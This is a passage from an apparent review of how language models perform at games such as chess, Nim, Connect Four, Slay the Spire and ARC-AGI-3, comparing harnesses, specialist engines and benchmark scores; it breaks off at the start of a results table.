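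Success with external search shows that a language model can make good judgements, but the software still organises the look-ahead. Internal search is closer to the organisers' claim about Pokémon, because the model has to do the whole search in writing. Both methods depend on training with chess data, so neither shows what a general model can do from a prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models trained to predict the next token in chess data can learn to play strongly, but add that adapting general-purpose language models has proved much harder.

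The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in *ChessArena* is a fairly clean test of that harder task, since the model keeps its architecture and still plays in text. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved its play substantially, nearly to the level of much larger reasoning models. But those larger models couldn't beat Maia-1100, so the fine-tuned model was still a weak player.

Bhaskar and colleagues got much further with Queen, whose rating of 2697 is just below the median grandmaster's. Queen connects a 3-billion-parameter language model to the Leela network through new layers. At first, both models stay frozen while the new layers learn to carry information between them by training on questions about the board, starting with where the pieces stand and ending with what a piece could do after several more moves. The language model then learns from 15,000 positions with explanations written by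 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The final stage repeats a cycle seven times. Queen proposes three moves in a position and explains the position that each would lead to. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position. The researchers discard results that Stockfish shows to be worse than Queen's first answer, then train Queen on the rest. Each round teaches Queen to answer without an extra step of look-ahead that it previously needed. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one dip.

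Much of this gain may come from the language model learning to put Leela's judgement into words rather than learning to plan, because Leela was part of the system throughout and is 290 points stronger than the finished system. The researchers looked for simple copying in 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, and Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54% of them. This is weak evidence of independence, because an imperfect copy would also differ most often where several moves are about equally good.

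Novaknown argues the opposite in its headline, which gives the language model a rating of 514 without the engine. The comparison is unfair to the language model because Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela only from the version from before the seven rounds of training, which rated 1782 with Leela, not 2697. The 514 isn't really a measurement either, since the system lost all 32 games and every player in the paper that did so has the same rating. A small language model with 15,000 examples and no engine plays very bad chess, but we don't know from this experiment how much seven rounds of training would have improved it.

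### Tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four

Chess is too complex for anyone to know the perfect move in most positions, but in smaller games it can be known. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, an August 2026 study by Jakub Rada and Viliam Lisý, tested models on tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. The opponents included a random player, MCTS and, in tic-tac-toe and Nim, a program that plays perfectly.

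In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile. The study starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which in binary are 001, 011, 101 and 111. Every column contains an even number of ones, and the player who must move from such a position loses against perfect play. If the first player removes the whole pile of seven, for instance, the second can take three from the pile of five. That leaves 1, 3 and 2 (001, 011 and 010), and every column is even again. A player who knows this rule needs almost no look-ahead in Nim, but Connect Four has no such shortcut.

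Each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against a program that plays perfectly, moving first in half the games of each. The best possible results are 100 draws in tic-tac-toe and 50 wins in Nim. Only the three strongest models played Connect Four. Each played ten games against an MCTS program that ran 5,000 simulations per move.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe: draws | Nim: wins | Connect Four: wins against MCTS |
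|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 44 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 49 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 50 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 50 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 50 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 50 | 0 of 10 |

The strongest models are nearly perfect where a rule or a short look-ahead is enough, and they fail where the calculation is long. A limit on written calculation would produce this pattern, but lack of practice is the likelier cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays chess at a rating of 2201, and chess requires at least as much look-ahead as Connect Four. However, chess has a vast literature to learn from, while Connect Four has very little.

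Rada and Lisý conclude that the models go wrong in the opening, because they lost after an average of 10.3 of their own moves, while perfect play lasts 41 moves in total. After 10 moves each, however, the 42-square board is about half full and a single missed threat can end the game, so the losses could equally come from tactical mistakes. The result may also be out of date. In Game Arena's version of the game, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 398 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives it an expected score of 91% against the older model.

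Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe to find out whether models were recalling the game or working it out. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. This is the same game, because the nine numbers fit into a grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 79%, and the share for the open model GPT-OSS 120B fell by a similar amount. Three other models did slightly better than on the ordinary board. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, chose an optimal move 99% of the time, although it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries. Faulty recall can't explain most of the errors. Some models may find the grid harder to handle than the sums, though the three models' improvements are small enough to be chance.

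The study then tested REAPER, a harness meant to improve GPT-5 nano without training it. After each game, the model reviews every move and records whether the move was sound and, separately, whether it affected the result, so a good move in a lost game isn't marked down. After every 20 games, the model condenses these reviews into a short list of rules, which is added to later prompts along with similar past positions. This is level 1 help, since the model still chooses every move.

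After 100 practice games, REAPER drew 86.8% of its games against the perfect program. A simpler memory that credited every move with the final result drew 81.8%. An earlier design, adapted from a question-answering system, drew none, mostly because it produced illegal or unreadable moves. Reliable output therefore mattered far more than learning from experience. Rada and Lisý tested REAPER only on tic-tac-toe with this one small model, so we don't know whether such a memory would help in Connect Four, where much stronger models lost every game to MCTS.

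## Slay the Spire: planning against chance alone

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game. Its enemies follow set patterns, with some random branches, and never adapt to the player. The player therefore has to estimate probabilities and plan far ahead, but doesn't have to model an opponent. If language models lose at poker and Pokémon mainly because they misjudge their opponents, they should do much better at Slay the Spire.

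Researchers have used both the original game and its sequel, which went on sale in unfinished form in March 2026. Both games have difficulty settings called Ascension levels, which run from A0, the easiest, to A20 in the original and A10 in the sequel. In the original, players can also choose to face an extra final boss, the Heart.

### A turn and a run

A run has three acts and about 50 floors. Each act is a branching map of rooms that ends in a boss fight. The player starts with a small, weak deck. On each turn of a fight, they draw a hand of cards, normally five, and spend limited energy to play some of them. Some cards deal damage, and others give block, which absorbs damage from attacks. Each enemy shows its next move, so the player can prepare. After most fights, the player may add one of several offered cards to the deck. The player also picks the route, buys and removes cards, and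 collects relics, which have permanent effects.

The player can see which cards are left in the draw pile but not their order, and doesn't know what enemies and rewards lie ahead. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) puts a typical run with one of the sequel's characters at about 800 decisions, 85% of them in combat. The other 15% can matter just as much. Taking more cards often helps a player survive the next few fights but hurts later, because the final bosses have so much health that only a deck whose damage keeps growing during the fight can beat them.

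### Will a block card turn up?

Suppose a deck has 15 cards, three of which give block, and the player is about to draw five. The chance of drawing none of the three is

12/15 × 11/14 × 10/13 × 9/12 × 8/11 ≈ 26.4%

so the chance of at least one is 73.6%.

The odds change as cards leave the draw pile, because the game reshuffles the discarded cards only when that pile runs out. If the first hand had no block card, all three are among the ten cards left. The chance of at least one in the next hand is then

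1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6) ≈ 91.7%

A good player makes the same calculation when choosing rewards. Adding five attack cards would make this a 20-card deck and cut the chance of drawing a block card in the opening hand from 73.6% to 60.1%. The attacks may still be worth taking if they end fights sooner.

A model that reasons in writing should be able to do this arithmetic, since GPT-5.4 made almost no errors in hide-and-seek when it knew its opponent's rules. It is much harder to judge what a card will be worth 30 floors later, and no short formula gives the answer.

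### What memory added in AgenticSTS

In May 2026, a public benchmark by AGI-Eval listed no wins at A0 in the sequel for any of five model configurations, and no run got past floor 33. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result to show how hard the game was for LLMs, then tests its own harness.

AgenticSTS writes a new prompt for each decision, whereas many harnesses send the model a full transcript of observations and actions each time. The prompt contains a limited amount of material from five layers. The first two are fixed instructions and a description of the current state with its legal actions. The third holds facts about the relevant cards, relics and enemies, and the fourth holds summaries of earlier runs. The fifth holds strategy guides, and AgenticSTS includes a guide only when its trigger applies, such as a certain kind of fight.

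Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games at A0 with each of five versions, always as the Silent, one of the sequel's characters.

| Version | Wins |
|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no guides or summaries | 3 of 10 |
| Full prompt, no guides or summaries | 4 of 10 |
| Guides written by people | 6 of 10 |
| Guides filled in from templates | 6 of 10 |
| Guides written by people, plus summaries of earlier runs | 6 of 10 |

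The largest improvement came with the guides, and the summaries added no wins. But the difference between three and six wins could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.37), as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Pooling the versions with guides and comparing them with the two without still gives p ≈ 0.15.

The project's weakest version already won three games. The developer of Slay the Spire 2 reports that players, including beginners, win 16% of their runs at A0.

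The evidence that the harness as a whole mattered is stronger. Cheng and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in two public harnesses that keep a growing transcript, and it lost all five games in each. With the full version of AgenticSTS, it won 6 of 10. If the public harnesses were as good, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. Memory may not explain the gap, however, because one of the public harnesses produced frequent invalid actions, and AgenticSTS also makes many small decisions for the model. Gemini made a median of 67 strategic decisions per run, while fixed rules or a faster model handled roughly 500 others. That puts AgenticSTS somewhere between level 1 and level 2 help.

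The harness did not enable every model to win. Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost all five games with guides and summaries from Gemini's games, and all five without them. Qwen got further with this memory and DeepSeek less far, but five games are too few to show that the memory caused either change.

### SpireClimb and the rise of autumn 2026

Epoch AI published SpireClimb, a benchmark covering both games, on 14 October 2026. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen 2026, written with Benjamin Ou) reports that frontier models could barely beat the game "months ago" but now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

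*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that the models play the sequel from screenshots and can consult the game's wiki. A wiki supplies facts but doesn't calculate anything, so access to it is closest to level 1 help. Chen, Yu and Komiyama give SpireClimb's best results as 98% at A0 in the original, 20% at A20 with the Heart, and 35% at A10 in the sequel. The best human players win more than 80% of their runs. Typical players win 11–20% of the A10 runs they upload to a statistics site, depending on the character and the version of the game. The best models therefore do much better than typical players but much worse than the best ones.

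The pace of progress is clearest in the sequel. In May, five model configurations won no runs at A0, and by October the best model won about a third of its runs at A10. A10 is much harder than A0; Chen and Xie's RL agents win 80% of runs at A0 and 8% at A10.

The result in May did not show a lasting limit of LLMs. A model of that generation was already winning games in another harness, and newer models improved within months, much faster than prompted models had improved at poker. The failures at A0 did not reflect a limit of LLMs, but the remaining failures at the hardest settings still could.

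Newer models also seem to improve results more than memory does. Guides and summaries raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate from 30% to 60% at A0, though that difference may not be real. Newer models won 35% of games at a far harder setting, using a wiki instead of strategy guides selected for each situation. But the two harnesses differ in other ways, so a fair comparison would require running a newer model in AgenticSTS.

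A high win rate at A0 is also some evidence against the idea that errors must accumulate when a language model works through a long task. Winning 90% of 50-floor runs requires an average chance of losing of only about 0.2% per floor, compared with about 3% for a 20% win rate. A0 forgives many small mistakes, but the models must be avoiding nearly all the fatal ones over hundreds of decisions.

### Eleven losses for GPT-6 Astra

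Chen and Xie had much less success with GPT-6 Astra, which SpireClimb also covers. They gave it a full text description of what a player can see, a numbered list of legal actions, a strategy note it could update, and its notes on its last four actions. This is level 1 help, without the wiki. Astra lost all 11 of its A10 runs, although it reached the final bosses in five. A player with a true win rate of 35% would lose 11 in a row only about 1% of the time.

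The missing wiki or the short memory could explain the difference, but Astra also lost eight runs when it had the wiki and played from screenshots, in a set-up much like SpireClimb's. Chen and Xie leave these runs out of their statistics because they did not record the random seeds, the numbers that determine each run's chance events. All eight runs also used the same character. Epoch AI's published data don't link to logs of individual runs, so Chen and Xie could not check those logs for the cause. SpireClimb's 35% is best read as what a strong model can achieve in a favourable set-up, and the same model may do much worse in others.

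The losses may have more to do with long-term planning than with draw odds. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models played at the highest difficulty. The models struggled in the second half of runs and died because they put safety first. This would be consistent with repeatedly choosing what helps in the next fight and reaching the final bosses with a deck that can't beat them.

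### Engines for both games

In the original game, a specialised program is far ahead of the language models. *Amber Eye*, by a developer who goes by 8e9f, won 90 of 100 runs at A20 with the Heart, while the best model in SpireClimb won 20%. 8e9f says the program is modelled on AlphaZero, began with almost no knowledge of the game, and learned from about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. It searches 262,000 positions per move and can't see the random seed. It plays only one character, the Ironclad, so the 70-percentage-point gap is approximate, but differences between characters are unlikely to account for most of it.

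In the sequel, the order of LLMs and specialists depends on which specialist one picks. The table gives win rates at A10.

| Player | Game version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Xie's RL agents, no search | 0.107.1 | 8% |
| Spire Mentor, tree search in combat | 0.107.1 | 9% |
| Best LLM in SpireClimb | 0.107.1 | 35% |
| AlphaDefect, no search | 0.111.0 and 0.113.1 | 62–77% |
| AlphaDefect with search | 0.111.0 and 0.113.1 | 68–80% |

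The figure for Spire Mentor comes from Chen and Xie's test of it. Spire Mentor's author reports 14%, from a version of the software that wrongly gave out rewards between the two final bosses. On either figure, the best published LLM result was ahead of both specialists on version 0.107.1. In Chen and Xie's direct comparison, GPT-6 Astra got slightly further than their RL agents on the same 11 seeds, reaching floor 34.5 on average against 32.8. The RL agents won one of those runs, but we can learn very little from that, because a player who wins 8% of the time would lose all 11 about 40% of the time.

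AlphaDefect beat them all by a wide margin in November 2026. It played later versions of the game, so the exact gap to SpireClimb's 35% is uncertain. But human players lose at least 80% of their uploaded runs on those versions, so they are not easy. AlphaDefect did as well in the released game as in its developers' tests, winning 645 of 866 runs (74%) on a public livestream.

Both RL projects used PPO, as Hamburg's team did in Pokémon Emerald, and most of their agents learned from similar numbers of decisions. The two projects' results still differed widely, which shows how much a specialist's strength depends on its design. This is also a reason to be cautious about any single contest between RL and LLMs.

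#### Giving a card credit for later fights

AlphaDefect has one neural network for each character, each trained on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions. Training combines full runs with practice fights that start from saved positions.

An RL system has to work out which of several hundred decisions led to a win. AlphaDefect does this on two timescales. For a move in combat, the credit for later events shrinks by 5% with each further decision. Under that rule, a card chosen before a 50-move fight would get only 8% of the credit for what happened afterwards. For card choices and other decisions outside combat, the credit shrinks only at each later decision of that kind, so an early card can still get credit for a fight many floors later. Chen, Yu and Komiyama did not test this feature separately, so how much it contributed to the success is unknown.

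AlphaDefect searches ahead only in difficult fights. It reshuffles the hidden cards for each simulation so that it can't exploit their true order. On the main test runs, search added between 2.7 and 5.8 percentage points, so most of AlphaDefect's strength comes from what the network learned during training.

Chen and Xie also found that winning depends on choices outside combat. For one character, the Regent, they used Spire Mentor's search in combat and their own agent to choose the cards and the route. This combination won 70 of 400 runs, compared with 18 when Spire Mentor made every decision. With the Ironclad, however, the combination won fewer runs than Spire Mentor did alone, 52 compared with 67.

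#### The specialist has a harness too

The game engine does some of AlphaDefect's arithmetic. It gives the network the damage and block each card would produce after all modifiers, and the health the player would lose by ending the turn immediately. Chen, Yu and Komiyama removed this information from a partly trained Ironclad network and continued training it. The network at first lost almost every run, then recovered to a win rate of 49%, compared with 57% for a copy that kept the information.

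The test used one training run per version, and the network had already learned a good deal with the information available. But it suggests that exact damage figures are useful but not essential, much as they were for the GPT-5.6 Luna player in Pokémon. The models in SpireClimb had to work out these figures from the screen. If being given the figures also gained them about eight points, most of their gap to AlphaDefect would remain.

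## Unfamiliar grid games in ARC-AGI-3

People have written a great deal about chess and Pokémon, so a language model may play them well partly from memory. ARC-AGI-3 removes most of that advantage by using 135 small grid games invented by designers at the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests and contests for AI. The player gets no rules or stated goal. The games involve no chance and no opponent, so of the three capacities on the PokéAgent organisers' list, they mainly test spatial planning. They also test whether the player can work out how an unknown game behaves.

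### One game and its score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games in which the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours each turn and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo, or click any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar images, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark.

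ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a public game, code-named ls20, in which the player moves around a map, puts a symbol through several transformations and brings it to an object that it matches. A newcomer knows none of this and has to find out which shape the keys move, discover what transforms the symbol and guess that matching is the goal. Only then can they plan a route, which is the part that A* handled for the language models in Pokémon Emerald.

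The score compares the player's number of actions with people's. Ten members of the public tried each game. If h is the median number of actions among those who completed a level, and the agent took a actions, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

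(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

In official tests, a run ends when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%", but this figure is for people as a group. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of its ten testers solved every level, so a typical person playing all the games would score well below 100%.

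### The 2025 preview contest

In July and August 2025, before the full release, the Foundation published three games and invited developers to build agents for three others they couldn't see. Simple exploring agents took the first two places.

The winner was StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs. In games that use clicks, a player can click any of 4,096 cells, and most clicks do nothing. StochasticGoose trained a small image-processing network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and favoured those actions. In vc33, a public game about adjusting the volumes of objects to reach set heights, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what was clickable.

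Blind Squirrel, which came second, explored each game as a graph, with distinct screens as points and actions as arrows between them. It dropped actions that changed nothing or led back in a loop. Whenever it completed a level, it worked backwards through the graph to label each screen with its distance from success. It then trained a small network on those labels to rank actions in the next level.

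A graph saves effort because many sequences of moves lead to the same screen. With four directions, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. But if only the player's position on a map of 100 squares changes, the graph has 100 points and at most 400 arrows to test.

| Agent | Method | Score | Levels | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions have effects | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
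| Fluxonian | LLM with a purpose-built language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph and learned ranking | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and an LLM | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | LLM, crashed often | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with rules | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 |

The result is less one-sided than the rankings suggest. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, Fluxonian, which used an LLM, scored higher than Blind Squirrel, but teams were competing to complete the most levels. The exploring agents completed more levels by trying far more actions. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per completed level, while Fluxonian used about 2,400.

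ARC Prize acknowledges that brute force could solve some of the preview games. It describes the preview score as a plain ratio of action counts, without the square, and agents could take hundreds of thousands of actions. For the full version, the Foundation checked that a million random steps did not beat any level after the first. The new limit on actions would also have stopped StochasticGoose early. People need fewer than five actions for the first level of vc33, so an official run would end on that level before the 25th action, long before the agent could learn anything from those 350 clicks.

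### From half a percent to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 opened on 25 March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The prompt told the model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. It had no tools, but it could keep notes in its replies, which makes this level 1 help.

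ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common ways these two models failed. They saw what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. They mistook a new game for one they knew from training. They sometimes beat a level without understanding why, so the success didn't help them later. In all three cases the models failed to understand the game, and a model must understand a game before it can plan a route.

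Scores rose within months. The table shows results on the semi-private set, 55 games that the Foundation has not published. The Standard harness is the arrangement just described. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a separate condition, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
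|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the dates and the highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list the harness. The Standard scores for the last models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the Foundation released on 4 December. The best Standard score in that report is Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so the higher figures for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon must come from the adapter.

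Comparisons across the two columns are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold gain in under two months. Cheaper models have not caught up. In October, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model at 5.8%.

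ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares action counts. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Its notes in the Standard harness resembled a compact code. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra meant to make them. The note is a spatial plan written in text, for a game that no walkthrough covers. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

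Developers may have trained the newer models on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, which used static grid puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' number code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, a developer could generate thousands of lookalike games. If training on such games caused the rise in scores, the scores would be weaker evidence of how models handle truly new situations, but strong evidence that the failures in March came from a lack of training.

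### Why the official ranking restricts harnesses

The Foundation wants its ranking to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for, but a harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the games. To show an extreme case, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions. A subtler harness might contain strategies that suit ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The official ranking therefore excludes public-game scores and specially built harnesses, whose developers report their own results on a separate leaderboard.

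In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that had the model write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% on the same games in the official set-up. Part of the increase comes from reruns. Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game on which a model scored below 80%, and kept the better score.

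NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in the company's AVO harness and compared this with a "30% model baseline". The 100% was scored on the public games, which the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made easier than the semi-private games used for the 30% baseline. The difference therefore overstates how much the harness improved the score.

Developers and the Foundation also disagree about what counts as a specially built harness. About a day after launch, Symbolica published results from Arcgentica, a harness in which one agent directs several others and receives short summaries from them. In the online discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv passed on the developers' statement that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who co-founded the Foundation, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts.

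### Do the gains carry over to new games?

The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that success on games a harness designer has seen doesn't transfer to others. Its main evidence is a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, which lets the model search its past observations by writing Python. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but the model scored 0% on another game, BP35, with or without it.

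These two games don't support that conclusion very well. According to the same paper, the researchers built their harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33 and had no access to the other public games. TR87 is not one of those three, so unless the Duke team had seen it in some other way, their harness helped enormously on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to play, as the Foundation acknowledges, so something other than misreading the grid caused its zero without the harness.

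The 2026 contest on Kaggle is a better test because entries play hidden games without internet access and on limited hardware. ARC Prize reports that all three leaders at the end of June used language models. Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with StochasticGoose, was first again, this time with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that plays by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse. The third-place developer's best score came with all of the harness's extra components turned off, and the developer found that results on the public games did not predict results on the hidden ones well.

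Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored a similar 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agent tests guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts. It had no training on the test games and no separate network to guide exploration, unlike StochasticGoose. These systems give the model level 3 help, which evidently works on games their designers never saw.

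A harness could also help by carrying lessons from one game to the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which completed 25.8% of levels alone and 65.8% in a harness called prime-agent. The model still completed 65.8% when the researchers wiped what the harness had stored from earlier games, so the whole gain came from how the model played within each game.

### OpenAI's complaint and the second leaderboard column

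OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official set-up, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, handicapped the model. The score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings in its standard API, one that retains the reasoning and one that condenses old context. Sol then solved all six levels of a game called cd82, in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

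The Foundation answered that a single set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, which include requiring each model to write down everything it will need. OpenAI wanted to know what its model could do when it kept its memory. In September, the Foundation began reporting both measurements.

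GPT-6 Astra's results show how much this memory matters.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, a little reasoning produced worse results than none, probably because a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which carries over, while hidden reasoning is lost. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning off. It would have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from keeping a record of the game so far.

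Astra's 99.9% score depended on both the memory and the strength of the model, although TNW concludes in its headline that the score "came from a harness, not the model". The adapter contains nothing about the games and plans no moves. Similar settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which would put it at around 40% even if OpenAI started from the higher public-game figure.

### A test for other harnesses

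ARC-AGI-3 suggests a way to tell what a harness adds. A harness that helps only on games its designer has seen probably contains the designer's knowledge. If it also helps on new games, the model already had an ability that it didn't show with the bare prompt. The new games have to differ enough from the old ones, because a strategy that suits all grid puzzles would help on hidden grid puzzles too. Retained reasoning passes even this stricter test, since OpenAI offers it for any task.

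Passing doesn't show that the model did all the work. A Python tool is useful in almost any game, but it does part of the calculation for the model. The Provider Adapter supplies only memory, so Astra's 99.9% counts as pure LLM reasoning under the definition used here, though outsiders can't see whether a model uses its own tools behind its interface.

Most of the harnesses for poker and Pokémon would fail in these unfamiliar games. PokerSkill's tables are useless outside poker, and Deepest's guidebook covers one stretch of one Pokémon game. The memory and self-checking in the PokéAgent organisers' agent are more general. Running that agent in an unfamiliar adventure game, without its reference maps, would show whether memory and self-checking help a model that has no route to remember.

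## Models that write their own simulator and search

In one of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each game's rules as a program and used the program to plan. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried a similar idea on board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a "code world model", a Python simulator of the game, which a search algorithm used to choose moves. This is level 3 help. It also makes language models harder to compare with search, because the search can't run without the simulator and the language model doesn't play.

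### From written rules to a player

The system first plays five games with random moves and records them. Gemini receives the records and a plain description of the rules. It writes functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, determine whose turn it is, work out what each player can see and award points.

Software tests whether this code produces the same next position, legal moves and rewards as the real game for every move in the recorded games. When a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and repairs the code. The system keeps many versions and usually chooses to repair one that passes most of its tests or has had few repairs so far. It stops when a version passes every test, or after 500 calls to Gemini.

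For games with hidden information, Gemini also writes an inference function, which takes everything one player has seen and done and returns a complete game history consistent with it. Gemini can also write a value function to estimate how good an unfinished position is. No test can check those estimates, so the system has different versions play one another in the simulated game and keeps the best. Value functions improved play in only two of the ten games in the study.

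During a real game, MCTS runs 1,000 simulations before each move. In games with hidden information, a variant called Information Set MCTS starts each simulation from a newly sampled history. It pools the results of all positions that look the same to the player, so it can't choose a different move for each possible hidden position.

### A worked example: Quadranto

Lehrach and colleagues invented Quadranto for the study. Two players on a 4 by 4 board try to catch each other by moving onto the other's square. They start on random squares, one in the top left quarter and the other in the bottom right. Each turn, a player moves one square or stays put. Players know their own square but only the quarter their opponent is in. After 20 moves without a catch, the game is a draw.

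Suppose the program starts on c3 and the opponent moves first. The program then learns that the opponent has entered the top right quarter.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | | ? | |
| **b** | | | ? | |
| **c** | | | program | |
| **d** | | | | |

The opponent can only have come from a2 or b2, so it must now be on a3 or b3. The inference function should return one of those two histories. To test the returned history, the software replays it in the simulator and checks that it produces the same observations the program actually received. A history in which the opponent moves from a1 to a2 fails, because a2 is still in the top left.

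The search then runs about half of its simulations with the opponent on b3 and half with it on a3. If the opponent is on b3, moving up wins immediately. If it is on a3, moving up puts the program on b3, next to the opponent, which can then catch the program by moving down. The search averages the two outcomes and compares the result with the averages for the other moves.

Lehrach and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of inference function, which infers only the current position. Its test checks that position against only the latest observation, so a position with the opponent on a4 would pass even though no single move could have reached that square.

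### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

The researchers compared this system with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves from the same rules and sample games. Each pair played 200 games, and each side went first in half of them. A player that failed to produce a move or made an illegal one forfeited the game. The results below use the inference functions that return a full history. An asterisk marks the four games invented for the study.

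| Game | Result for the search program | Forfeits by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
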